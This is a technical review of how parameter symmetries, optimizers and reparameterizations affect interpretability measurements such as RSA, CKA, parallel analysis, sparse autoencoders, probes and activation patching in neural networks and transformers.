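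The geometry becomes unique if we choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares. For a given product M = W₂W₁, these are the balanced weights, which satisfy W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. It follows that

(W₁ᵀW₁)² = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = MᵀM

so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of MᵀM. The function and the inputs then determine the RSM, even though the hidden units can still rotate.

The conserved quantities of gradient flow therefore affect the geometry of hidden activations. For example, three linear networks can learn the same function, made up of two patterns with strengths 3 and 1, and still have different RSMs. If the weights are balanced, the first pattern counts 3 times as much as the second in the RSM. If the outgoing weights start much larger than the incoming ones, as in the earlier example, it counts about 8.4 times as much. If the incoming weights start larger by the same amount, it counts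 only 1.07 times as much.

Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to weight noise could explain why real systems often have a geometry that reflects their task. They proved that random noise in the weights does the least damage when the sum of the squared activations and squared outgoing weights is as small as possible, which also makes the RSM unique. In the hierarchy task, that RSM follows the categories. Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data, however, both allow almost any geometry.

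They found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained from small weights to recognise handwritten digits. After training, its RSM clearly showed the ten digit classes. They then changed the weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Every training image kept its predicted class, but the network no longer computed exactly the same function. In a separate test, exact symmetries were enough to hide the digit classes in the RSM.

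### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how the known symmetries affect the RSM. Let v be the list of one neuron's activations on all the inputs. That neuron contributes the matrix vvᵀ to the RSM, and the RSM is the sum of these contributions. Here a "feature" means such a list of activations, and the symmetries can change the features in three ways:

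- **Addition** introduces a neuron with zero outgoing weights, or a group of neurons whose effects on the output cancel.
- **Duplication** replaces a neuron with several copies that share its outgoing weights. Three copies contribute three times as much to the RSM as one.
- **Scaling** is the familiar rescaling of a neuron. If its activations grow by a factor c, its contribution grows by c².

Adding or duplicating neurons changes a network's width, so Theiss and colleagues extend the orbit to include networks of different widths. GELU networks lack the scaling symmetry but can still have added or duplicated neurons.

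The RSM therefore splits into two parts:

RSM = (weighted sum of essential contributions) + (weighted sum of auxiliary contributions)

The essential part comes from features that the function requires. The graph of a ReLU network's function bends along the boundary where a neuron switches on, unless other neurons cancel the bend. Every network in the orbit needs at least one neuron at each remaining bend, though it may be active on either side. The auxiliary part comes from all the other neurons. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can give its contribution any positive weight, so the auxiliary part can be much larger than the essential one.

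### Two networks that compute XOR

Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, the task of telling whether two inputs have opposite signs. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons on the four inputs (±1, ±1). The 296 networks that reached a very low loss fell into six types, which form two families. With d = (x₂ − x₁)/2 and s = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and after rescaling to give round numbers, one network from each family is

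f₁ = 2·ReLU(d) − ReLU(d + 1) + ½
f₂ = ReLU(s + 1) − 2·ReLU(s) − ½

Both output ½ when the signs differ and −½ when they match. They disagree on some other inputs, such as (0, 0), where f₁ is −½ and f₂ is ½.

| Input | Output of both networks | Hidden activations of f₁ | Hidden activations of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −½ | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | ½ | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | ½ | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
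| (1, 1) | −½ | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

The correlation between their RSMs is −0.03, so the networks show no resemblance under RSA. Suppose we give the first network a third neuron with activation c·ReLU(s + 1), copied from the second network, and set its outgoing weight to zero. The first network still computes f₁ exactly, but its geometry becomes more like that of the second.

| Scale c of the third neuron | Correlation with the original f₁ network | Correlation with the f₂ network |
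|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

At c = 3, RSA shows almost no similarity between two networks that compute the same function and almost perfect similarity between two that compute different functions. A researcher could detect this neuron by its zero outgoing weight, but two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 1 and −1 would have the same effect on the correlations and be harder to notice.

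### How far can the score move?

Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible similarity scores grows with every extra ReLU neuron until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the activation function, the inputs and the reference geometry, such as a table of brain responses, but not on what the network computes.

The range is widest when the inputs are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1. A single ReLU neuron can then have any set of nonnegative activations on those inputs. This makes it possible to imitate any reference RSM:

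1. For each pair of inputs, add a neuron that is active on those two inputs and silent on the rest. Apart from the diagonal, which RSA ignores, it affects only that pair's entry in the RSM.
2. Scale each added neuron so that the entries follow the pattern of the reference.
3. Set the added neurons' outgoing weights to zero, so that they don't affect the output.
4. Scale down the original neurons' activations until they barely affect the RSM, and scale up their outgoing weights to compensate.

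We can then bring the correlation with the reference as close to 1 as we like, or close to −1 by reversing the pattern in step 2. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, but 44 extra neurons are enough. Adding the same amount to every entry does not change a correlation, so we can shift the pattern until one pair needs no neuron.

Small sets of high-dimensional inputs are often affinely independent. For example, up to 785 images of 784 pixels each can be affinely independent.

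With more inputs, some geometries become impossible. For example, no ReLU network's RSM on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 can correlate positively with a reference in which only −1 and 1 are similar to each other, because a ReLU neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0. But using more inputs doesn't solve the problem in general, because if the reference comes from another network with the same activation function, the correlation can still approach 1, whatever that network computes.

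### Choosing the smallest weights

The same paper shows that a rule for choosing among the equivalent weights can restore the link between function and geometry. The main rule minimises the sum of the squared weights and hidden biases. As before, this balances each ReLU neuron, so the length p of its incoming weights and bias equals the length q of its outgoing weights. The neuron's activations are proportional to p, so its contribution to the RSM is proportional to p², which now equals pq. Rescaling does not change this product, which measures how strongly the neuron contributes to the function.

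Under the conditions below, the rule also sets the weights of unnecessary neurons to zero, which removes the auxiliary part. Each essential feature then affects the geometry according to how much it contributes to the function. In the XOR example, the third neuron disappears and the correlation with the second network returns to −0.03. Theiss and colleagues prove that each of the six types of XOR network has a unique smallest-norm geometry, which stays the same however many neurons we add.

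This uniqueness result has two main conditions. The neurons at the function's bends must be able to produce the whole function without other neurons, and the network must be large enough to contain them. The function f(x) = x fails the first condition because it has no bends, yet a ReLU network still needs neurons to compute it, for example as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Second, the changes in the function's formula at its different bends must be linearly independent. A tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1 fails this test. Its formula changes by x + 1, −2x and x − 1 at the three bends, and these changes add up to zero. Two networks can compute it:

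ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
ReLU(1 − x) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1)

After each neuron is rescaled to balance it, both networks have the smallest possible norm. At x = 2, however, all three neurons in the first network are active and their outputs cancel, while all three in the second are inactive. Both networks satisfy the rule, and with six or more neurons, mixtures of the two also satisfy it.

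The second condition limits how many bends the function can have. With n inputs and one output, n + 1 numbers describe the change at each bend, so at most n + 1 of these changes can be independent. A network with few inputs and hundreds of bends therefore cannot meet the condition, though its geometry might still be unique for another reason.

Theiss and colleagues also analyse the rule of minimising the sum of the squared activations and squared outgoing weights, which has a similar uniqueness result. This rule depends on the chosen inputs and sometimes has no solution. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 2) outputs zero on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. We can therefore keep enlarging its incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing weight, and the sum will keep falling without reaching a minimum.

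### Do trained networks come close to this choice?

Gradient descent can favour small weights even without weight decay. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that when the training inputs are orthogonal, gradient flow in two-layer ReLU networks ends with weights whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest that fits the data. The paper describes the question as largely open for regression on other kinds of data.

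A network's norm can be close to the minimum even when its geometry is far from the unique minimum-norm geometry. Suppose the first XOR network has its smallest-norm weights, and we add the idle third neuron with c = √2. The total norm is then only 25% above the minimum, but the correlation with the second network rises from −0.03 to 0.92. Weight decay would eventually remove this neuron, because its incoming weights receive no gradient while its outgoing weight is zero. Without weight decay, the neuron could remain.

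Experiments on trained networks give mixed results. The geometry of the digit classifier that Braun and colleagues trained from small weights reflected its task. But *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network in which a feature's share of the variance in activations was a poor guide to its role. The network was trained to report one easy and one hard feature of its input, and its final layer used both in the same way, as yes-or-no answers. But the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations, and the hard one for only about 5%.

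This imbalance can distort RSA results. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared networks trained on features of varying difficulty. Two networks that computed whether the sums of different sets of features were odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

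Among larger vision models, similar geometry also did not predict similar performance. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tested how accurately simple models could recover physical measurements from the activations of eight vision models. Across the 28 pairs of vision models, CKA similarity had almost no correlation (0.03) with the difference in accuracy. This may be because the measurements are only five numbers, while the activations usually have 1,024 dimensions, so many different geometries can contain the necessary information. The vision models compute different functions, so this result does not isolate the effect of parameter symmetries.

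*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared nine similarity measures with ten measures of behaviour across 19 vision models. It concluded that some widely used similarity measures may not correspond directly to how models behave.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers more hope of recovering a meaningful geometry. It argues that minimal solutions to hard tasks share a core geometry, which raw RSA and CKA scores can miss because features unrelated to the task dominate the scores. It proposes correcting the scores for these features. Theiss and colleagues agree that a meaningful geometry can exist, but they doubt that harder tasks alone will produce it, because developers usually train larger networks for harder tasks and the extra neurons give the geometry more freedom to vary.

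None of these studies measures how close the hidden layers of large trained models are to the smallest-norm geometry. A high similarity score between two such models therefore needs supporting evidence, such as similar behaviour or similar effects when researchers remove matching features.

### A component count that depends on the axes

The risk is smaller for a transformer's residual stream, because its known symmetries are rotations, which do not affect RSA or CKA. But rotations may change other statistics computed from the same activations.

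Abdullah Karasan examined one of them in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*. The statistic, called parallel analysis, estimates how many directions in a set of activations carry more variance than chance would produce. Arrange the activations in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. The method then has three steps:

1. Find the directions of greatest variance, called principal components, and measure the variance along each.
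2. Shuffle the entries of each column separately, which breaks any relationship between the columns, and measure the variances again. Repeat this many times.
3. Starting with the largest, count the components whose variance exceeds nearly all the shuffled values for that position, and stop at the first that does not.

Shuffling keeps the variance of each column and, on average, removes the covariances between columns. The comparison therefore depends on how the axes divide up the variance. Suppose two-dimensional activations vary only along the first axis, with variance 4. Their covariance matrix is

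[4 0; 0 0]

Shuffling changes nothing, because the columns had no relationship to begin with. The observed variance of 4 does not exceed the shuffled value of 4, so the count is 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

[2 2; 2 2]

The largest variance is still 4, but shuffling now reduces the matrix to about [2 0; 0 2]. With enough tokens, 4 clearly exceeds the shuffled value, and the count becomes 1.

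Karasan also proved that no reference made only from the activations can avoid this problem while keeping the exact values in each column. If such a reference respects every rotation, it must keep all the covariances, so it cannot test whether they arose by chance. One alternative is to compare the data with random noise of the same total variance, which respects rotations but does not keep each column's values.

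Karasan measured the practical effect in five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The test used the component count in a score meant to show whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Karasan applied five rotations to each model and tested each version on three collections of questions, which gave 75 comparisons. The rotations changed the models' outputs only by rounding error.

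In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79% of the texts, and the decision about whether the text contained the evidence changed for 26%. Most counts changed slightly, and the median fell from 39 to 37.

Karasan ran two controls that help explain the result. The first repeated the analysis on four of the models with new random shuffles but no rotation, and none of the 1,200 decisions changed. The second removed a preparation step that rescales every coordinate to the same variance, since that step also depends on the axes. The rotation then left the observed variances exactly the same, so only the shuffled reference could change the count. The rotation still changed 1,141 of 1,200 counts.

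Karasan also tested two scores based on inner products between tokens, which rotations do not affect. Under rotation, these scores changed by at most 0.00000005, which is rounding error. In this test, they also told the two kinds of text apart about as well as the original score did.

The experiment had no correct count to compare with, so the 26% figure does not estimate how often decisions based on parallel analysis are wrong. The rotations also tended to spread variance more evenly across the coordinates than the original axes did. But compression methods such as QuaRot do rotate the residual stream of language models, so someone who ran parallel analysis before and after that step could get different counts even if the model's function had not changed.

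## Do separately trained transformers share a coordinate system?

Rotating the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, along with every matrix connected to it, leaves the output unchanged. The architecture therefore gives no reason for a single coordinate to have its own meaning, or for coordinate 217 of one model to correspond to coordinate 217 of another. Yet trained models contain a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest.

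Tim Dettmers drew attention to these outlier coordinates in large transformers, where they can be up to 20 times as large as any other. If the axes had no special role, a large feature would spread over all d coordinates, and each would carry about 1/√d of its length, or about 3% when d is 1,280. A feature that lies mostly on one coordinate suggests that the model or its training treats the axes differently from other directions. Researchers then say that the stream has a privileged basis.

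### The search for a cause

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the problem in a language model with 200 million parameters. They used kurtosis to measure how unevenly a token's vector spreads over the coordinates. For entries xᵢ with mean μ,

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector of 1,280 entries with only one nonzero entry has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore a sign of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule them out, since features aligned with the axes could also follow a bell curve.

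The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation of its activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. The team then tested possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale and so treats all axes alike. The outliers remained and were, if anything, slightly more extreme.
- **Rounding error.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss.
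- **Training in rotated axes.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, so transformers do not need the special axes.

In the last experiment, when all layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the axes that the layers used for their computations. Only slight traces remained when every connection to the stream had its own rotation. The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, and they grow large only when many layers use the same axes.

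This suggested that Adam, which rescales the gradient of each stored weight separately, was responsible. Elhage and colleagues suspected this but did not claim to have proved it.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 3). Plain gradient descent moves the weights against this vector in any coordinate system. Adam's first step depends mainly on the signs of the entries, so it moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction of −(1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only the first coordinate. In the original axes, that step is in the direction of −(4, 3).

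*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) tested the suspicion directly by training a 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model, but a result from such a small model doesn't rule out other contributing causes in larger ones.

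In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) tested whether Adam benefits from the usual axes. At each step, they rotated the gradient, let Adam compute an update in the rotated axes and rotated the update back. Rotations that mixed all the network's weights slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for a vision transformer, but had little effect on a ResNet image classifier.

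Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm. Rotating the residual stream mixes the weights in the matrices that read from it in this way, which may help explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no loss of performance. So Adam can exploit the usual axes of weight space even though the model does not need special axes in its residual stream.

GPT-2 even trained faster when Adam worked in rotated axes taken from the singular vectors of the gradients. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that simplified versions of three recent optimizers, Muon, SOAP and SPlus, all choose axes from the gradient, take an Adam-like step in those axes and rotate the result back. If the weights rotate, the chosen axes rotate with them, so the original axes on the rotated side of the matrix no longer affect the step.

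### Does Muon remove the outliers?

Changing the optimizer alone is not enough. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
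| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the architecture | 0.04 |

One change replaced the separate learned scales in RMSNorm with a single scale for all coordinates. The other placed a learned matrix between the embeddings and the residual stream, so that outliers Adam created in the embeddings could spread out. With only one of the changes, excess kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on which change was made. The embeddings and the normalisation scales can therefore make the axes special, as can the optimizer for the hidden layers.

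Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest entry in an activation vector to the median entry. Muon gave the lowest ratio and, surprisingly, Shampoo gave the highest, although its basic update is also rotation-equivariant. Higher learning rates raised the ratio with every optimizer. The differences are smaller in fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four of eight tasks, slightly higher on two and nearly equal on the other two.

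### Each run has its own special coordinates

The most extreme outliers, called massive activations, occur mainly at one token, usually the first. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant, the head puts most of its attention on this same token, called an attention sink. Park and colleagues still found attention sinks in their model without outliers, so sinks don't require massive activations.

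In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) examined how these coordinates develop. The table lists the three largest coordinates at the sink token in three runs of Pythia-410m, a language model with a 1,024-dimensional stream.

| Run | Largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

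No coordinate appears twice, as we would expect if each run's coordinates were random. In the run that the team followed in detail, the set of three coordinates was fixed after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Those coordinates held 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end.

Measurements of the weights that write to the large coordinates again suggest that Adam is responsible. The raw gradient pushed these weights to grow about a hundredth as strongly as weight decay shrank them. After Adam rescaled the gradient, its push was stronger than weight decay, so the large coordinates could survive. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates outlasted others.

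Adam treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, but it applies the same rule to every axis. A training run can therefore have special coordinates, but their index numbers are arbitrary, as they are for neurons.

If Adam aligned all of a model's features with the axes, two runs that learned the same features would differ only in the order, and perhaps the signs, of their coordinates. If it aligned only a few outliers, the rest of the residual stream could differ by any rotation.

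### Using one model's dictionary on another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared the residual streams of separately trained models in two sets. The first set was two-layer transformers with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional stream, trained on sequences of three kinds of brackets to predict how deeply the brackets were nested and whether they matched. Five of these models shared fixed input and output matrices, and another five shared nothing. The second set was nine public runs of Pythia-70m, which has a 512-dimensional stream.

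The test had three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one run.
2. Use it to reconstruct the activations of another run on the same inputs.
3. Find the rotation R that brings the second run's activations as close as possible to the first's, apply R and try the reconstruction again.

The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean.

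| | Bracket models, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without R | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance with R | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of R from the identity | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| √(2d) | 11.31 | 32.00 |

In the bracket models with shared input and output matrices, the rotation brought the score to within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on its own run. From these results, McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a rotation.

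The failure without R is good evidence that the runs do not share coordinates, but the success with R is weaker evidence that they share features. McCann also gave an autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariances as the activations. In the bracket models with shared matrices, the autoencoder explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance of this noise, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated activations. A high score may show little more than that the rotation has roughly matched the means and covariances of the two sets of activations.

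Explained variance also gives the most weight to the longest vectors. If the first token's vector in a 256-token sequence is 50 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for about ten times as much variance as all the others together. An autoencoder could then score about 0.9 by reconstructing only that vector.

A stricter test is whether the same features fire on the same tokens. McCann ran one autoencoder on both models and correlated each feature's activity across them. In Pythia-70m, the mean correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after, depending on the layer. If the two streams differed only by a rotation, the correlation after rotation would be close to 1. McCann calls the remaining difference small, but these figures suggest that it is large.

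Comparing the weights leads to a similar conclusion. McCann looked for permutations, rescalings and rotations that would turn one bracket model with shared matrices into another, but the best match still left substantial differences. The effects of removing components from one model also correlated only moderately with the effects in the other (0.52 to 0.69). A rotation seems to account for an important part of the difference between runs, but not all of it. This agrees with the earlier averaging experiments on small language models, where also allowing rotations lowered the loss barrier but did not remove it.

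### Is the rotation random?

McCann also argues that R looks like a uniformly random rotation. The first piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix I, which for any rotation satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·trace(R)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, so a distance near √(2d) shows only that this sum is close to zero. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average. A permutation that leaves exactly one in place has trace 1, and for d = 512 its distance from the identity is √1022 ≈ 31.97, almost the same as the measured 31.99.

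The second piece of evidence is the eigenvalues of R, which give the angles through which it turns different planes. McCann found no detectable difference between these angles and those of random rotations. This rules out some structured matrices that the trace alone cannot, such as one that turns every plane by 90 degrees, which also has a trace of zero.

The eigenvalue test does not rule out permutations, however. Shifting every coordinate one place along, with the last moving to the front, gives 512 eigenvalues whose angles are evenly spaced around the circle. This permutation would pass the test, and its distance from the identity is exactly 32. More generally, R's eigenvalues do not depend on the axes used to describe it, so they cannot show whether R lines up with the original axes.

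A third, more informative measurement is the distance from R to the nearest permutation, which was 29.6, about what McCann expects for a random matrix. The distance would be zero if R only reordered the coordinates, and about 22.6 if it also flipped half of their signs. The two streams therefore differ by much more than the order of their coordinates.

This result doesn't rule out special coordinates in each run. If R matched three outlier coordinates of one model exactly to three of the other and rotated the remaining 509 dimensions at random, the distance to the nearest permutation would fall by only about 0.1. Most of the stream could therefore lack preferred axes even if a few coordinates dominate the activations at certain tokens.

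A random-looking R is also not evidence of shared features. Fitting a rotation to two unrelated sets of vectors would produce one too.

### The problem of the matching decoders

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different runs and compared their decoders without applying R. In the middle layers of Pythia-70m, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best similarity was between 0.91 and 0.93.

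This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, its feature directions should be rotated too. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves a direction nearly perpendicular to its original orientation. McCann's Pythia dictionaries have 4,096 directions, and even the best match among that many random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

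McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes. But the decoder has to reconstruct the same activations that the encoder reads, so rotating the activations should affect both. McCann also writes that feature directions disagree until the rotation is applied, which contradicts the high similarity.

One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their decoder directions changed little during training. A large dictionary of nearly random directions can reconstruct many kinds of activations, which would be consistent with the good score on random noise. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights would test this explanation, as would checking whether applying R to one decoder raises or lowers the similarity. Until then, the decoder match is poor evidence that the models share features.

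Paulo and Belrose (2025) identified a similar risk in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind initialised from the same random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, they warn that matches between its dictionaries at neighbouring layers probably depend on the shared seed.

### How well do autoencoders agree on a single model?

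Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations with different starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other autoencoder. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and about 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries were larger. Pairs of ReLU autoencoders agreed more than pairs of the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

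Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model and dictionary size differed and only the decoder directions had to match.

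Removing the features that reappeared damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries spanned similar subspaces. The following example shows how this can happen. One dictionary might describe a three-dimensional space with the directions

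(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another with

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

Both sets span the whole space, but the highest cosine between them is 0.67, so none of the features match at a threshold of 0.7.

Two dictionaries from the same model can disagree even though they share its coordinates, so this disagreement isn't caused by a rotation between models. Researchers who find that dictionaries from two models disagree therefore need to know how much two dictionaries from one model would disagree.

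### Moving features, probes and steering vectors

If a rotation U takes the activations of model A to those of model B, a feature direction v in A becomes Uv in B. The same rule applies to a probe, a vector w whose inner product with an activation a detects some property, because

(Uw)·(Ua) = w·a

Researchers also have to rotate a steering vector, which they add to the activations to change a model's behaviour, before using it in the other model. To fit the rotation U, they run both models on the same text, record the activations at the same tokens and subtract each model's average activation. When they move a probe between models, they may also need to adjust its threshold, because the average activations can differ.

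McCann tested vectors across runs without this step. In the bracket models with shared input and output matrices, a vector that changed the reported nesting depth worked equally well in other runs because the shared output matrix fixed its direction. Another vector had to be about four times as strong to have the same effect in other runs. In Pythia-70m, where the runs shared no weights, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the run they came from.

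McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the Pythia experiments measured only how much the predictions changed, which can't show that a vector had the opposite effect. A vector in an unfamiliar direction could also change the predictions by disrupting the model. The experiments tested only unrotated vectors, so they don't show whether the fitted rotation restores the intended effect.

Models from the same training run need less correction than models from separate runs. McCann compared Pythia-70m at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found that the rotation aligning them was about half as far from the identity as the rotation between separate runs. An autoencoder trained at the earlier step still failed at the later one, with an explained variance of −0.86, but applying the rotation raised this to 0.73. McCann also cites a 2024 study in which autoencoders usually transferred between a base model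 and its chat version, which starts from the base model's weights.

A rotation between two separately trained models may still map a particular feature incorrectly even if the overall reconstruction is good. Researchers can test a transferred probe on labelled examples that they did not use to fit the rotation. They can test a transferred steering vector by checking whether it changes the intended behaviour in the second model without disrupting other behaviours.

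## Which interpretability measurements are the same for all equivalent weights?

Rotating a model's residual stream changes the numbers in a probe, but a probe rotated to match still detects the same property. Rotation can also change the component count in parallel analysis, and no conversion restores the original count. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a simple test that applies to almost any measurement.

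### A test for any measurement

The test extends the audit of gradient scores in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. A researcher applies a known symmetry to a copy of the model's weights, confirms that both versions give the same outputs, runs the analysis on both and compares the results. If the results differ and the symmetry gives a rule for converting one version's coordinates into the other's, the researcher applies the rule and compares again.

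If the results for the original and transformed weights agree only after conversion to the same coordinates, they describe the same computation, but the raw numbers can't be interpreted without knowing which coordinates they came from. If the results disagree even after conversion, the measurement depends on more than the function the network computes. Analyses with random steps also need to be repeated on the unchanged model, to show how much their results vary when the weights stay the same.

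If a measurement gives the same result for equivalent sets of weights, this shows only that it is unaffected by the symmetries the researcher tried. For example, a score that stays the same under rescaling may still differ after a general invertible change of basis inside an attention head.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, used the test to decide what to measure with a Jacobian lens. At each layer, the lens multiplies an activation h by a matrix J, the average derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at that layer. It then normalises the result and applies the unembedding to rank tokens. Mazaheri doubled the residual stream of the language model Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onward and adjusted the rest of the network to compensate, which changed no output score by more than 0.000014. As the theory predicts, the average diagonal entry of J doubled at layer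 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, so the size of J is not determined by the function the network computes. The tokens' ranks barely moved, because Jh doubles at every layer and normalisation removes the factor of two.

The choice of transformation matters, because doubling the stream at every layer would have left J unchanged. Numerical precision matters too, since the same construction drifted by about 3% in a 16-bit format. Mazaheri's rewritten network computes the same function as the original, but its architecture is slightly different because it needs an extra multiplication on the path around each block.

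### Which methods pass?

The table shows whether common measurements on a transformer stay the same under its symmetries, which are reorderings and rescalings of neurons, invertible changes inside attention heads, and rotations of the residual stream.

| Measurement | At equivalent weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient of the output with respect to the input | Same |
| Effect of removing a whole head | Same |
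| Effect of patching a full activation vector | Same |
| Linear probe | Same predictions after converting the probe |
| Sparse autoencoder on the residual stream | Same features after converting the encoder and decoder |
| Activation of a GELU neuron | Same after renumbering |
| Activation of a ReLU neuron | Same after renumbering and rescaling |
| One coordinate of the stream, a query, a key or a value | Different |
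| Entries or norm of a separate query or key matrix | Different |

The gradient with respect to the input is the same for all equivalent weights because it depends only on the function the network computes, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out. In a language model, however, the input is a list of tokens, so researchers usually take the gradient with respect to the token embeddings. Rotating the residual stream rotates this gradient but doesn't change its length or its inner product with the embedding, a common score for how much a token matters.

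Removing a whole head by setting its output to zero has the same effect for all equivalent weights, because a rotation leaves the zero vector unchanged. Replacing the output with the head's average output also has the same effect, because the average rotates along with everything else.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, to test whether that activation carries the information that changes the output. If a symmetry turns every activation h into Ah, it also multiplies the copied vector by A, and the later weights undo A. Patching a full vector therefore gives the same result for any invertible A.

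Patching a single coordinate does not give the same result for all equivalent weights. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) in the first run and (0, 1) in the second. Copying the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives (0, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the activations become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Copying the first coordinate now gives (−0.71, 0.71), which is the second run's entire activation.

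Some experiments add random noise of a fixed size instead. If the noise is added to the residual stream and is equally strong in every direction, its average effect is the same for all equivalent weights, because rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged. The effect of noise added to a head's keys can differ between equivalent weights, because some weights make the keys 100 times as long, and the same noise then has almost no effect.

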